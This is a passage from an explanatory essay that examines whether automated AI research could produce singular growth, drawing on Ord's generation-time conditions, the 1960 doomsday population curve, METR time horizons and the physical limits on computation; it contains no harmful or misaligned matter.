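| 2 years | 6.0 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 26 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 4 years | 380 | 16 | 12 |
| 4.5 years | 9,400 | 23 | 15 |
| 4.81 years | infinite | 28 | 18 |

Growth as the tenth power of time is still fast by ordinary standards. It produces a 6,000-fold rise in twenty years, compared with a million-fold rise for the exponential.

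In this model, software efficiency goes to infinity while computing power stays constant, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. Efficiency could not literally become infinite, even on a computer free of physical limits, because a researcher's work would then take no operations at all. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound on what AI might do, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

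For computing power to reach a singularity, hardware must follow the same equation. If A is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys and spending is constant, then computing power and AI labour are both proportional to A, and the exponent is again 1 + λ − β. The kA² law is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0, where nobody duplicates work and chips never get harder to improve. Solomonoff suspected that λ might be above 1, because he thought the parts of one large machine would share ideas far better than separate scientists do. A machine n times as large would then produce much more than n times as much science.

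### Estimating the exponent

Past progress gives a way to estimate whether λ exceeds β. If the number of researchers and the level of technology both grew exponentially for a long time, Jones's equation implies that the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the research workforce equals λ/β. For example, if software efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every 18 months, the ratio would be 1.5 and full automation would lead to singular growth.

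But this method gives only the ratio. Values of 0.8 and 0.5 have the same ratio as 0.4 and 0.25, but the first pair gives an exponent of 1.3 and the second gives 1.15. For the same initial growth rate, growth takes twice as long to reach infinity with the second pair. The method also attributes all the progress to researchers, although they had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments.

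It also involves a large extrapolation, because automation could multiply the number of researchers far beyond anything in the historical record. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard models let research be divided among any number of workers, so that each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. It calls this implausible, but still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion. If only a limited number of researchers could usefully work at once, the L in Jones's equation would stop rising, and with β above zero, growth would fall below exponential. Running the same researchers faster would avoid that limit, at least for the thinking part of their work, because it doesn't require dividing a problem among more researchers.

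### Bottlenecks and money

Computing power for experiments can also be a bottleneck. If AI labour and experiments count equally in research and the supply of computing power is fixed, doubling the labour has only half its former effect on a logarithmic scale, so λ becomes λ/2. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls from 1.3 to 0.9 and the model no longer has a singularity. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the exponent might fall by less.

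Tasks that still need humans have a similar effect. If humans must do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before. That speedup happens only once, while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so any fixed human share, however small, prevents a singularity. In the example with r = 1.3, the singularity would still occur only if the human share shrank by more than about 35% each time efficiency doubled.

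*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects with feedback through the wider economy. It models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. Better chips help software research, for example, and better software helps chip design. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes faster than exponential if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, so a sector that couldn't grow this way alone might do so as part of the network. Bottlenecks don't change this result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

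Feedback through money can also push the exponent in the earlier example above 1, the threshold for a singularity. With β = 0.9 the exponent was 0.9, but it would rise to 1.06 if computing power grew as efficiency to the power 0.2. With reinvestment alone, machines that build more machines in proportion to their number grow only exponentially, and Anbar Jafari and colleagues find that reinvested capital produces a singularity only if its returns increase with scale. The economists Trammell and Korinek still expect automating production alone to raise growth dramatically. They think automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it on its own.

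In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The date depends on software research being fully automated and on returns keeping the same form at every level of technology. The second assumption can't be confirmed from any finite record of progress.

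Ord counts this work among recent attempts to model explosive growth from AI doing AI research, which go back to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). In one of these papers, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that shorten the training time of their successors. If each generation trained faster than the last by enough to pass Moravec's threshold, AI labour would become unlimited by a definite date. According to Ord, they do not suggest that developers could keep making such improvements forever in practice, and he expects that research cannot reduce training time below some minimum.

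## Why each round of improvement would have to take almost no time

The growth law dA/dt = kA² assumes that every gain in computing power, however small, speeds up research from the moment it appears. In practice, engineers must design a faster chip, a factory must make it and somebody must install it before it can help with the next design. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) is largely about this delay. Ord calls it the generation time, which is the time one full round of the feedback loop takes, from one improved system to the next. He borrowed the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and he argues that the delay is pivotal to whether growth can be singular.

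### Rounds of fixed length

Ord illustrates feedback with a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel through the air and come back as a further increase. The volume rises in steps, but the steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well. By contrast, a round of AI or chip development can last months or years.

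Suppose each round takes a year and adds 0.1A² to computing power, A, which starts at 1. The smooth curve reaches infinity at year ten, but if the machines improve only once a year, the spreadsheet described earlier gives the correct values. Computing power is about 16,000 at year 15 and a number with 104 digits at year 20. The number of digits roughly doubles every year after that, but computing power is always finite.

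If each round takes a year, larger gains would not produce a singularity, because only ten rounds have ended by year ten and ten finite gains have a finite sum. Even if each round added e^A, where A is the current computing power, the total would grow as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller every year, and it would still be finite on every date. The same holds for rounds of unequal length if none is shorter than a week, since at most 521 fit into ten years.

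Only a narrow range of smooth growth laws produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. If improvement comes in rounds of fixed length, however, every law steeper than proportional growth has this result. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default.

### Ord's two conditions

A singularity becomes possible if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that growth in rounds has a singularity exactly when both of these conditions hold:

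- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite sum;
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps. The second is the boundlessness condition.

A singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite number and the gains to add up to infinity. If the generation times added up to infinity, only finitely many rounds would end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains would leave A finite. If the gains added up to a finite number, A would stay below a fixed ceiling no matter how many rounds there were.

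The two conditions together are enough. Let T be the sum of the generation times. Because the gains add up to infinity, for any given level, such as 10^100, some round carries A past it for good. That round ends before T, because the later rounds also take time. A therefore passes every level before T.

Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the rounds shrink towards zero, but their total time is infinite, as it is for the doubling times under A log A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 100.6 years. An observer would find it hard to tell these schedules apart. The millionth round ends after 14.4 years on the first and 13.5 years on the second, and lasts about half a minute on both.

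Ord gives the slower schedule enormous gains per round and the faster one tiny gains. On the 1/n schedule, each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. On the 1/n^1.01 schedule, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, which gains about 2 in the first 25 months and only about 516 by year 100. Seven months later, A has passed every finite level, whereas on the 1/n schedule it remains finite at all times.

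Real improvements don't arrive on an exact schedule. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models them as arriving at random times, each multiplying A by the same factor. It proves that A is certain to reach infinity in a finite time if the average waits between improvements add up to a finite total, and certain not to if the total is infinite. In this model, chance affects when a singularity happens but not whether it does. In one of the paper's examples, every improvement doubles A, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and each average wait is 24% shorter than the one before. The singularity then comes 19 months from the start on average, with a 5% chance that it comes before 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it comes after 31.9 months.

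### Why doubling time is not enough

Doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much it increases A. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A in two seconds. Ord points out that doubling time is therefore the wrong quantity for detecting a singularity when growth comes in rounds.

For example, suppose computing power starts at 2 and squares once a year, giving 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and then 1.5. These times halve like the waits in Yudkowsky's schedule, but computing power stays finite because each doubling time applies for a whole year. Adding up the doubling times would give infinity after two years, when computing power is actually 16. After ten years it is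 about 10^308.

A forecast made in doubling times can therefore omit how long each round of improvement takes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, considered how quickly AI software might improve if AI did the research. As Li and colleagues recount the calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. Nine doublings take 17 months, and the ninth takes only about 16 days. If training a new system and putting it to work took three months, each round would have to bring nearly six doublings to sustain a pace of one every 16 days.

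### A minimum of one day

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. We can see the effect of a minimum generation time by adding one to Yudkowsky's schedule, in which the first doubling takes two years and the singularity comes after four years. Each round in this schedule is one doubling, so generation time and doubling time are the same.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a day. The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the eleventh would have taken 17, so the minimum takes effect after ten doublings. By then, computing power has risen about a thousandfold, and the original singularity would have been a day and a half away. From then on, computing power doubles once a day. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches a singularity, but it still adds another 47 powers of ten in about 156 days.

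Other minimums give very different results.

| Shortest possible round | Doublings before the minimum takes effect | Total time for a 10^50-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 26 | 4 years and 2 minutes |
| 1 day | 10 | 4.4 years |
| 1 month | 5 | 17 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 167 years |

All four minimums rule out a singularity. With a one-second minimum, growth would be almost indistinguishable from a singularity in practice, while with a one-year minimum, it would be only a little faster than Moore's law.

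Growth is exponential in this example because each round doubles computing power, but the minimum time per round does not require doubling. If computing power squared every day after rising a thousandfold, it would pass 10^50 on the fifth day. If each round added a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear. Ord finds a fixed proportional gain quite plausible and uses it to divide an intelligence explosion into phases.

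### What sets the minimum

Ord gives rough estimates, without sources, of how long one round takes in several feedback loops. He estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, takes decades. Designing a better way to train a large AI model from scratch takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the software around a model that manages its tools and instructions, can take seconds.

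Some improvement loops are very short, but that does not mean the whole process could run at their speed. Ord gives the example of an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold without changing the underlying model. The agent might make some progress, but he expects the gains to run out quickly because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes the agent good at research. Such a loop could meet the theorem's condition on time but fail its condition on gains.

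Short software loops help even less with computing power itself. A better scaffold may accomplish more with each operation, but it does not make the chips do more operations per second. That usually requires new hardware, so each round of improvement has to include manufacturing. Designing chips faster does not shorten the chemical and optical steps of making them.

Training and experiments take time too. Faster computers shorten a training run of a given size, but developers may use the extra speed for larger runs. An experiment on a physical device also has to wait for the device. Adding machines does not remove all of these waits, because some research steps have to be done one after another, a point Li and colleagues credit to Chan and colleagues.

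Developers can reduce many of these delays. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that AI design cycles are already getting shorter, although humans are still involved. Simulations might also replace some physical tests. Ord accepts that AI might cut any of these times by a substantial factor. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how quickly they are falling but not how short they can become.

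Signal delay is different because no engineering can remove it. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal travels faster. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the 57th doubling would take less than a nanosecond, so everything involved in designing, making and testing the next machine would have to lie within 30 centimetres. That distance would halve with each further doubling and shrink to zero at the singularity. This is a strong argument against a literal infinity, but signal delay alone would still allow enormous growth, because computing power would already have risen by a factor of about 10^17 by the 57th doubling.

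### Many overlapping improvements

Many teams work on many parts of a computer at once, and small improvements arrive all the time. A smooth growth law might therefore describe progress better than a sequence of rounds, and smooth growth laws can have singularities.

But improvements can be frequent even when feedback is slow. Suppose a company starts a new project every day and each project takes a year. A new system then comes out every day, but the company designed each one with the help of systems that existed a year earlier, so the generation time is still a year. Starting projects every second would make the growth curve smoother without shortening the generation time.

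Li and colleagues analyse this case by adding a delay D to Jones's equation:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) (kA(t − D))^λ

A(t) is the level of technology now, and A(t − D) is the level when the AI systems now doing research were developed. The constants c and k set the overall speed. Improvements arrive continuously, but each one adds to the research workforce only after a delay D.

Li and colleagues prove that this equation has no singularity for any fixed delay above zero, as long as ideas get harder to find (β > 0). During the first period of length D, the workforce depends only on AI that already existed, so A reaches a finite level. That growth determines the workforce for the second period, which also ends at a finite level, and so on. Only finitely many periods fit before any date, so A is still finite on that date. Ord reaches the same conclusion for a simpler equation with a fixed delay,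 and adds that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough.

Growth can still be extremely fast with a delay. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.4 and β = 1.01, the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With a delay of three months, it never does, but the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

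In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a matching limit by following one small extra gain through repeated development cycles. In his model, each cycle multiplies the gain by at most R, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can double at most every six months. More researchers or computers bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle or a larger R can raise it. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so this again describes growth in the number of digits.

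Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel. If some improvements sped up research with no delay, that channel might produce a singularity by itself. But even a program that rewrites its own code has to finish the new version and start running it before it can benefit, so its delay may be tiny but is not zero.

The objection is much stronger as a defence of smooth models over a limited range. A smooth curve is a good approximation while the doubling time is much longer than the generation time, and it fails when the two become similar. Under the power law dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, the doubling time falls in proportion to 1/A^(r−1). If it starts at d and the generation time is D, the two become equal when A has risen by a factor of

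(d/D)^(1/(r−1))

If the doubling time starts at two years and each generation takes one day, that factor is 730 for r = 2 and about 3.5 billion for r = 1.3. A smooth model stays accurate over a wider range when growth accelerates less with each doubling.

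## Fitted curves that give a date for infinity

A curve that goes to infinity can match centuries of measurements, and its formula gives a date on which the measured quantity would become infinite. The best-known example is a curve fitted to the world's population. It has little to do with computers, but the date it gave has passed, so we can see how such a forecast fails.

### The doomsday equation

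Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began with the usual equation for a population of N individuals,

dN/dt = aN

where a is the yearly birth rate minus the death rate. For fruit flies in a bottle, a falls as N rises because the flies compete for food and space, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people might be different, since they can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster, so they let a rise with N:

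a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from data. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), a power law with an exponent above one, so it has a singularity.

To estimate the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

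where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The exponent in the growth law is then about 2.01, almost exactly the squared law that Moravec and others later used for computers. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, which is impressive for two thousand years of history described by three constants.

The fit put the date of infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error is too large to identify a particular day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of day was a joke.

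The formula gives these populations:

| Date | Population |
|---|---|
| Time of Christ | 95 million |
| 1958 | 2.7 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion |
| A year before the end | 179 billion |
| A day before the end | 62 trillion |
| An hour before the end | 1,400 trillion |

The article's most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Based on the article's figure for the Earth's land area, each person would have about 760 square metres one year before the fitted curve reaches infinity. One day before, each person would have about two square metres, and one hour before, there would be ten people on every square metre.

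Historians still disagree about how seriously the authors meant this. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, points out that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly admitted that the article was a joke. But MacEachern also finds a real argument in it, which is that if people cooperate too well for famine or disease to stop their growth, they have to limit it themselves. The authors proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

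They also defended the forecast on statistical grounds. Their last data point was from 1958, so they had to extend the curve by only 4% of the time it already covered. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

But the 4% measures only the extrapolation in time. Between the first data point and the last, the population on the curve grew about 28-fold, which is fewer than five doublings, and the forecast required infinitely many more. On a curve like this, a short step in time can be an enormous step in quantity, and the mechanism behind the growth has to keep working at every size along the way.

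Extending the curve backwards shows the same weakness. As the authors noted, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then thought the universe was 24 billion years old.

### When the population left the curve

The forecast did well for its first three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, the world's population growth rate peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963. The formula required only about 1.6% that year, so the population pulled ahead of the curve. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, while IBTimes UK says it began to fall behind around 1993.

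By then the growth rate had been falling for thirty years. To stay on the curve, it would have had to rise to 3% in 1993 and to 10% by the start of 2017. The total didn't reveal the change at first because the population had earlier grown faster than the curve, so it could grow more slowly for a while before falling behind. Anyone checking the forecast against the total would have found it accurate in 1990, although the change was visible in the growth rate much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding.

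A month before the date on which the formula reaches infinity, Popular Science put the world's population at about 8.3 billion. The formula gives 2.1 trillion for the same day. IBTimes UK cites United Nations projections that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers held a conference in Vienna on the predicted date to discuss the future of civilisation and the value of such predictions.

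The population curve could not have continued much longer in any case, because human generations take a minimum time. A minimum generation time also rules out a singularity in computing. Under the formula, the population doubles in about half the time left before it reaches infinity, which is 33 years from 1960, 13 years from 2000 and 5 years from late 2016. No amount of cooperation would have let children born in 2016 have children of their own by 2021. Yakovenko similarly expects hyperbolic growth to break down once the time left is comparable to a human life.

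The population didn't get near that limit. Growth of 2.3% a year doubles a population every 30 years, and people can reproduce faster than that. They chose to have fewer children as contraception spread and more women went to school and took paid work. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors had asked for. Their equation had no term for these changes. A physical limit means that growth must stop eventually, but it may stop much earlier for reasons left out of the model.

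### Other dates from the same data

If population growth really had a singularity, we might expect the data to agree on when it would be. Yakovenko fitted population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that they do not follow a single curve. His equation is

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

which has the same form as Moravec's equation for humans and computers working together, so growth shifts from exponential to hyperbolic as N rises. Up to about 1700, the best fit has T = 2,800 years and goes to infinity in the year 3130. After 1700 the squared term becomes about four times as strong, and the date of infinity moves to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

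A careful forecaster in 1700, using this equation and the data up to then, would have missed the later curve's date for infinity by 1,100 years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years. That claim depended largely on the 1960 calculation's assumption that one formula held for the whole period. The earlier curve had fitted more than eleven thousand years of data, but it would have given a population of only 0.8 billion today.

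Even after 1700, the date depends on choices that the data don't determine. If population follows a hyperbola, a plot of one divided by the population against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Yakovenko's line reaches zero in 2030. But he also recounts that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, got decent fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050 by adjusting the exponent on the time left to 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which its author also considers a reasonably nice fit. These different dates can all fit because, over the years with data, a higher exponent largely offsets a later date.

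After 2000 the points rise above Yakovenko's straight line and no longer head for zero. He therefore replaced the time left, t_s − t, with

√((t_s − t)² + τ²)

where t_s is 2030 and τ is now a constant of 32 years. When the date is far off, this is almost the same as the time left, so the new curve keeps the good fit to the past. It never reaches zero, so the population stays finite. The curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062.

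Removing the infinity made the formula physically possible, and this curve fits more than three centuries of data, but its forecast already looks doubtful. The population figure of 8.3 billion for October 2026 is slightly above the curve's maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run a little below the United Nations' figures. The United Nations also expects growth to continue for about another half century.

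The hyperbola does describe population growth between 1700 and the 1960s, when the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population's size. This is evidence against both constant exponential growth and a steady approach to a ceiling over that period, and it fits the idea that more people meant more inventions. We can't infer from it what would happen at a population of a trillion, because the population has never been that large.

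### World output and information technology

David Roodman applied a more careful version of the method to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. As in the 1960 article, his model lets the growth rate rise with size, but it adds random shocks at every moment. Because a good or bad century speeds up or slows down later growth, the same starting point can lead to many different histories.

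Unlike a single fitted curve, Roodman's model gives a range of dates for infinity, with a median of 2047, and shows how surprising each period of actual history would be if the model were true. Growth in recent decades has been slow by the model's standards, which suggests that something has changed, as it had with population in the 1960s. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could speed up sharply or collapse.

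The shocks account only for uncertainty about what happens if the growth law holds. The law itself could change at higher levels of output, so even a wide range of dates can be too narrow.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested information technology more directly in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), using six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, they could statistically reject constant exponential growth, but not super-exponential growth with falling doubling times.

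This is good evidence that progress sped up over that period, and it supports Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration is older than Moore's law. It is much weaker evidence for a singularity, since falling doubling times are not enough to produce one. A change from mechanical calculators to electronic computers could shorten doubling times for a while even if computers were not used to design better ones.

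### Task horizons in AI

Some AI forecasts use a similar curve for a different quantity. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of attempts. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, allowed for growth of this kind to be exponential or faster. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d, all of them together take

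d(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = d/(1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. The first 22 doublings take four and a half years and raise the horizon from one hour to about two thousand working years. Infinitely many more fit into the last six months. In the growth laws described earlier, this is a power law with r of about 1.15. Any fixed percentage reduction would give a date for infinity, and with 5% the horizon would become infinite after ten years.

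The blogger titotal criticised this assumption in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025). One complaint was that the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. This follows from the series, whose sum contains d but not the starting horizon. The model takes 3.4 years to get from a horizon of one hour to one working year, or 2,000 hours, and 4.6 years if it starts from one second. A starting horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds little more than a year, whereas it would add almost six years if the doubling time were constant at six months. Titotal also objected that the accelerating curve matched METR's past data poorly.

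Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still defended acceleration. His side argued mainly from the definition of the horizon. An AI that could do every task at least as well as a person, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system ever exists, the horizon must go from finite to infinite on some date, and no exponential can do that. The group's later AI Futures Model links the horizon to the computing and research that go into AI instead of directly to the calendar, but it still allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last.

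The conceptual argument is a fair reason to expect the horizon to grow faster eventually, but it does not support a particular rate of acceleration, such as 10% per doubling, or show that the acceleration has begun.

Measurements have not settled this either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes recent growth in time horizons as exponential, or perhaps super-exponential. He also notes that METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours and that METR says it cannot estimate horizons beyond that. Growth from one hour to 16 is only four doublings. Under the 10% rule, four doublings would shorten a doubling time of six months to about four months, which is hard to distinguish from a one-time increase in speed.

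The computing used to train AI models is easier to count. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for the largest models it had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Growth by a constant yearly factor is exponential, however large the factor. The estimate also covers total computation, which a developer can double by running the same chips for twice as long, so the growth partly reflects longer training runs and larger budgets.

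### Infinities that belong to the measure

Lifland's argument depends on a kind of infinity that could happen. Ord gives the example of the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs on average before it fails. It goes to infinity as the failure rate falls to zero, just as the ratio of right to wrong answers on a test goes to infinity as the number of wrong answers falls to zero.

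Suppose the failure rate starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month. After m months, the number of tasks per failure is

100/(10 − m)

This is an exact hyperbola. It rises from 10 to 20 in five months, reaches 100 after nine and becomes infinite after ten. A forecaster who saw only these numbers might expect something extraordinary in the tenth month, but the success rate only rises in a straight line from 90% to its maximum of 100%.

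Physicists met the same problem in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, whose equations had singularities at both the event horizon and the centre. They took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came only from his choice of coordinates. Other coordinates remove it, but none remove the singularity at the centre. Ord suggests making the same distinction for measures of AI.

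A logarithmic scale cannot distinguish them, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. Only a scale that maps the whole range to a finite interval, such as a success rate, removes the infinity.

METR's time horizon behaves much like the time between failures. If an AI system has a constant chance h of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of L hours is about e^(−hL). The horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, which is 0.69/h. If h is 1%, the horizon is about 69 hours, and as h falls to zero, the horizon goes to infinity. A system might reach an infinite horizon by catching and correcting all its mistakes, without working any faster.

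Ord points out that such a system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark but might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning from experience. Other systems could do much harder tasks with far less computing. He also doubts that this infinity could drive a runaway feedback loop. The duration of the work an AI can complete becomes infinite, but a loop needs its rounds to become shorter.

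He is similarly cautious about effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software that uses it. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. Unlimited effective compute would help less with tasks that nobody has a clear way to score, so AI might still be worse than people at some things even if effective compute became infinite.

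Operations per dollar can go to infinity just as harmlessly, as with the slow computer that is given away. If a trillion operations cost ten cents and the price fell by one cent a year, operations per dollar would follow the same hyperbola as before and become infinite in ten years, when the price reached zero. A government subsidy could cause this without any change to the chips.

Computing power is one divided by the average time between one operation and the next across all machines, so it would be infinite only if that time fell to zero. This zero is much harder to reach than zero failures in a set of tasks or a price of zero, which are both possible. It would require either machines that switch in no time at all or infinitely many machines.

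## Physical limits on a single computer

A computer with finitely many parts could reach infinite computing power only if some of its parts switched in no time at all. Physics sets four main limits on such a machine, restricting how fast it can change state, how much it can store, how quickly its parts can communicate and how little heat it can give off. In *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, Beenakker (2007) traces the speed limit to quantum mechanics, the communication limit to relativity and the heat limit to statistical mechanics. The memory limit came from the study of black holes.

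### Speed

In quantum mechanics, two states are fully distinguishable if some measurement could tell them apart every time. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system with average energy E takes at least

t = πħ/2E

to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the energy above the system's lowest possible level. The system can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

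The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E_n, each with a weight p_n, and each turns like a clock hand at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

It starts at 1 and is zero when the two states are fully distinguishable. For any x that isn't negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term in the sum gives

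Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1. This is the theorem.

Physicists already had a similar limit based on the spread of a system's energy. It allowed arbitrarily fast changes, because even a system with a small average energy can have an arbitrarily large spread. The 1998 theorem ruled this out by setting a limit based on average energy. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) combined the two limits and showed that the combined limit is tight.

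A system reaches the maximum rate when it alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can change only half as fast, at about 3 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. Published figures for the ultimate speed of a computer therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on which case the writer uses.

Published figures for the maximum speed sometimes differ by a factor of four because some use an older limit. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann argued from the uncertainty principle that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where h is 2πħ. For a kilogram this is about 1.36 × 10^50, exactly a quarter of what the two-state formula gives. His figure is the right order of magnitude, but his derivation did not establish it. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) calls his treatment "largely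 disputed", partly because he misread the relation between energy and time.

The theorem does not limit a computer's energy, so a computer with twice the energy can change state twice as often. It also does not guarantee that a useful machine can run at the limit. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a computer needs much more structure than a chain of distinguishable states. However, *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) finds that real quantum computers do run at the maximum rate if E includes only the energy of the interactions that drive their logic gates, the parts that carry out single operations. Nearly all the rest of their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms.

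### Memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂N bits. Physicists measure the same quantity as entropy, S, which equals the number of bits times k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Jacob Bekenstein's limit of 1981, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) states it, is

S ≤ 2πkER/ħc

for a system of energy E inside a sphere of radius R, with c the speed of light. Bekenstein reached it by imagining that someone drops the system into a black hole. The system's entropy disappears from view, and the black hole's own entropy, which is proportional to its surface area, must grow by at least as much or the total would fall.

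One kilogram within a radius of one metre can store at most 2.6 × 10^43 bits, and a kilogram in a one-litre sphere can store at most 1.6 × 10^42. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) instead gives 10^17 bits as the maximum for any kilogram. That is roughly right for a kilogram squeezed into a black hole, but the limit rises with the radius R, so a kilogram that takes up more space can store more. The formula sets no maximum for R or for the energy E.

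### Communication

Because of the signal delay described earlier, two parts of a computer a distance d apart can't affect each other in less than d/c. For a machine 10 centimetres across, that is a third of a nanosecond. If each step of a calculation had to wait for a result from the far side, the machine could do at most three billion steps a second, however fast its parts were.

This limit applies to steps that depend on one another. It does not restrict the total number of operations, because separate parts of the machine can work at the same time. The delay increases with the machine's size.

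### Heat

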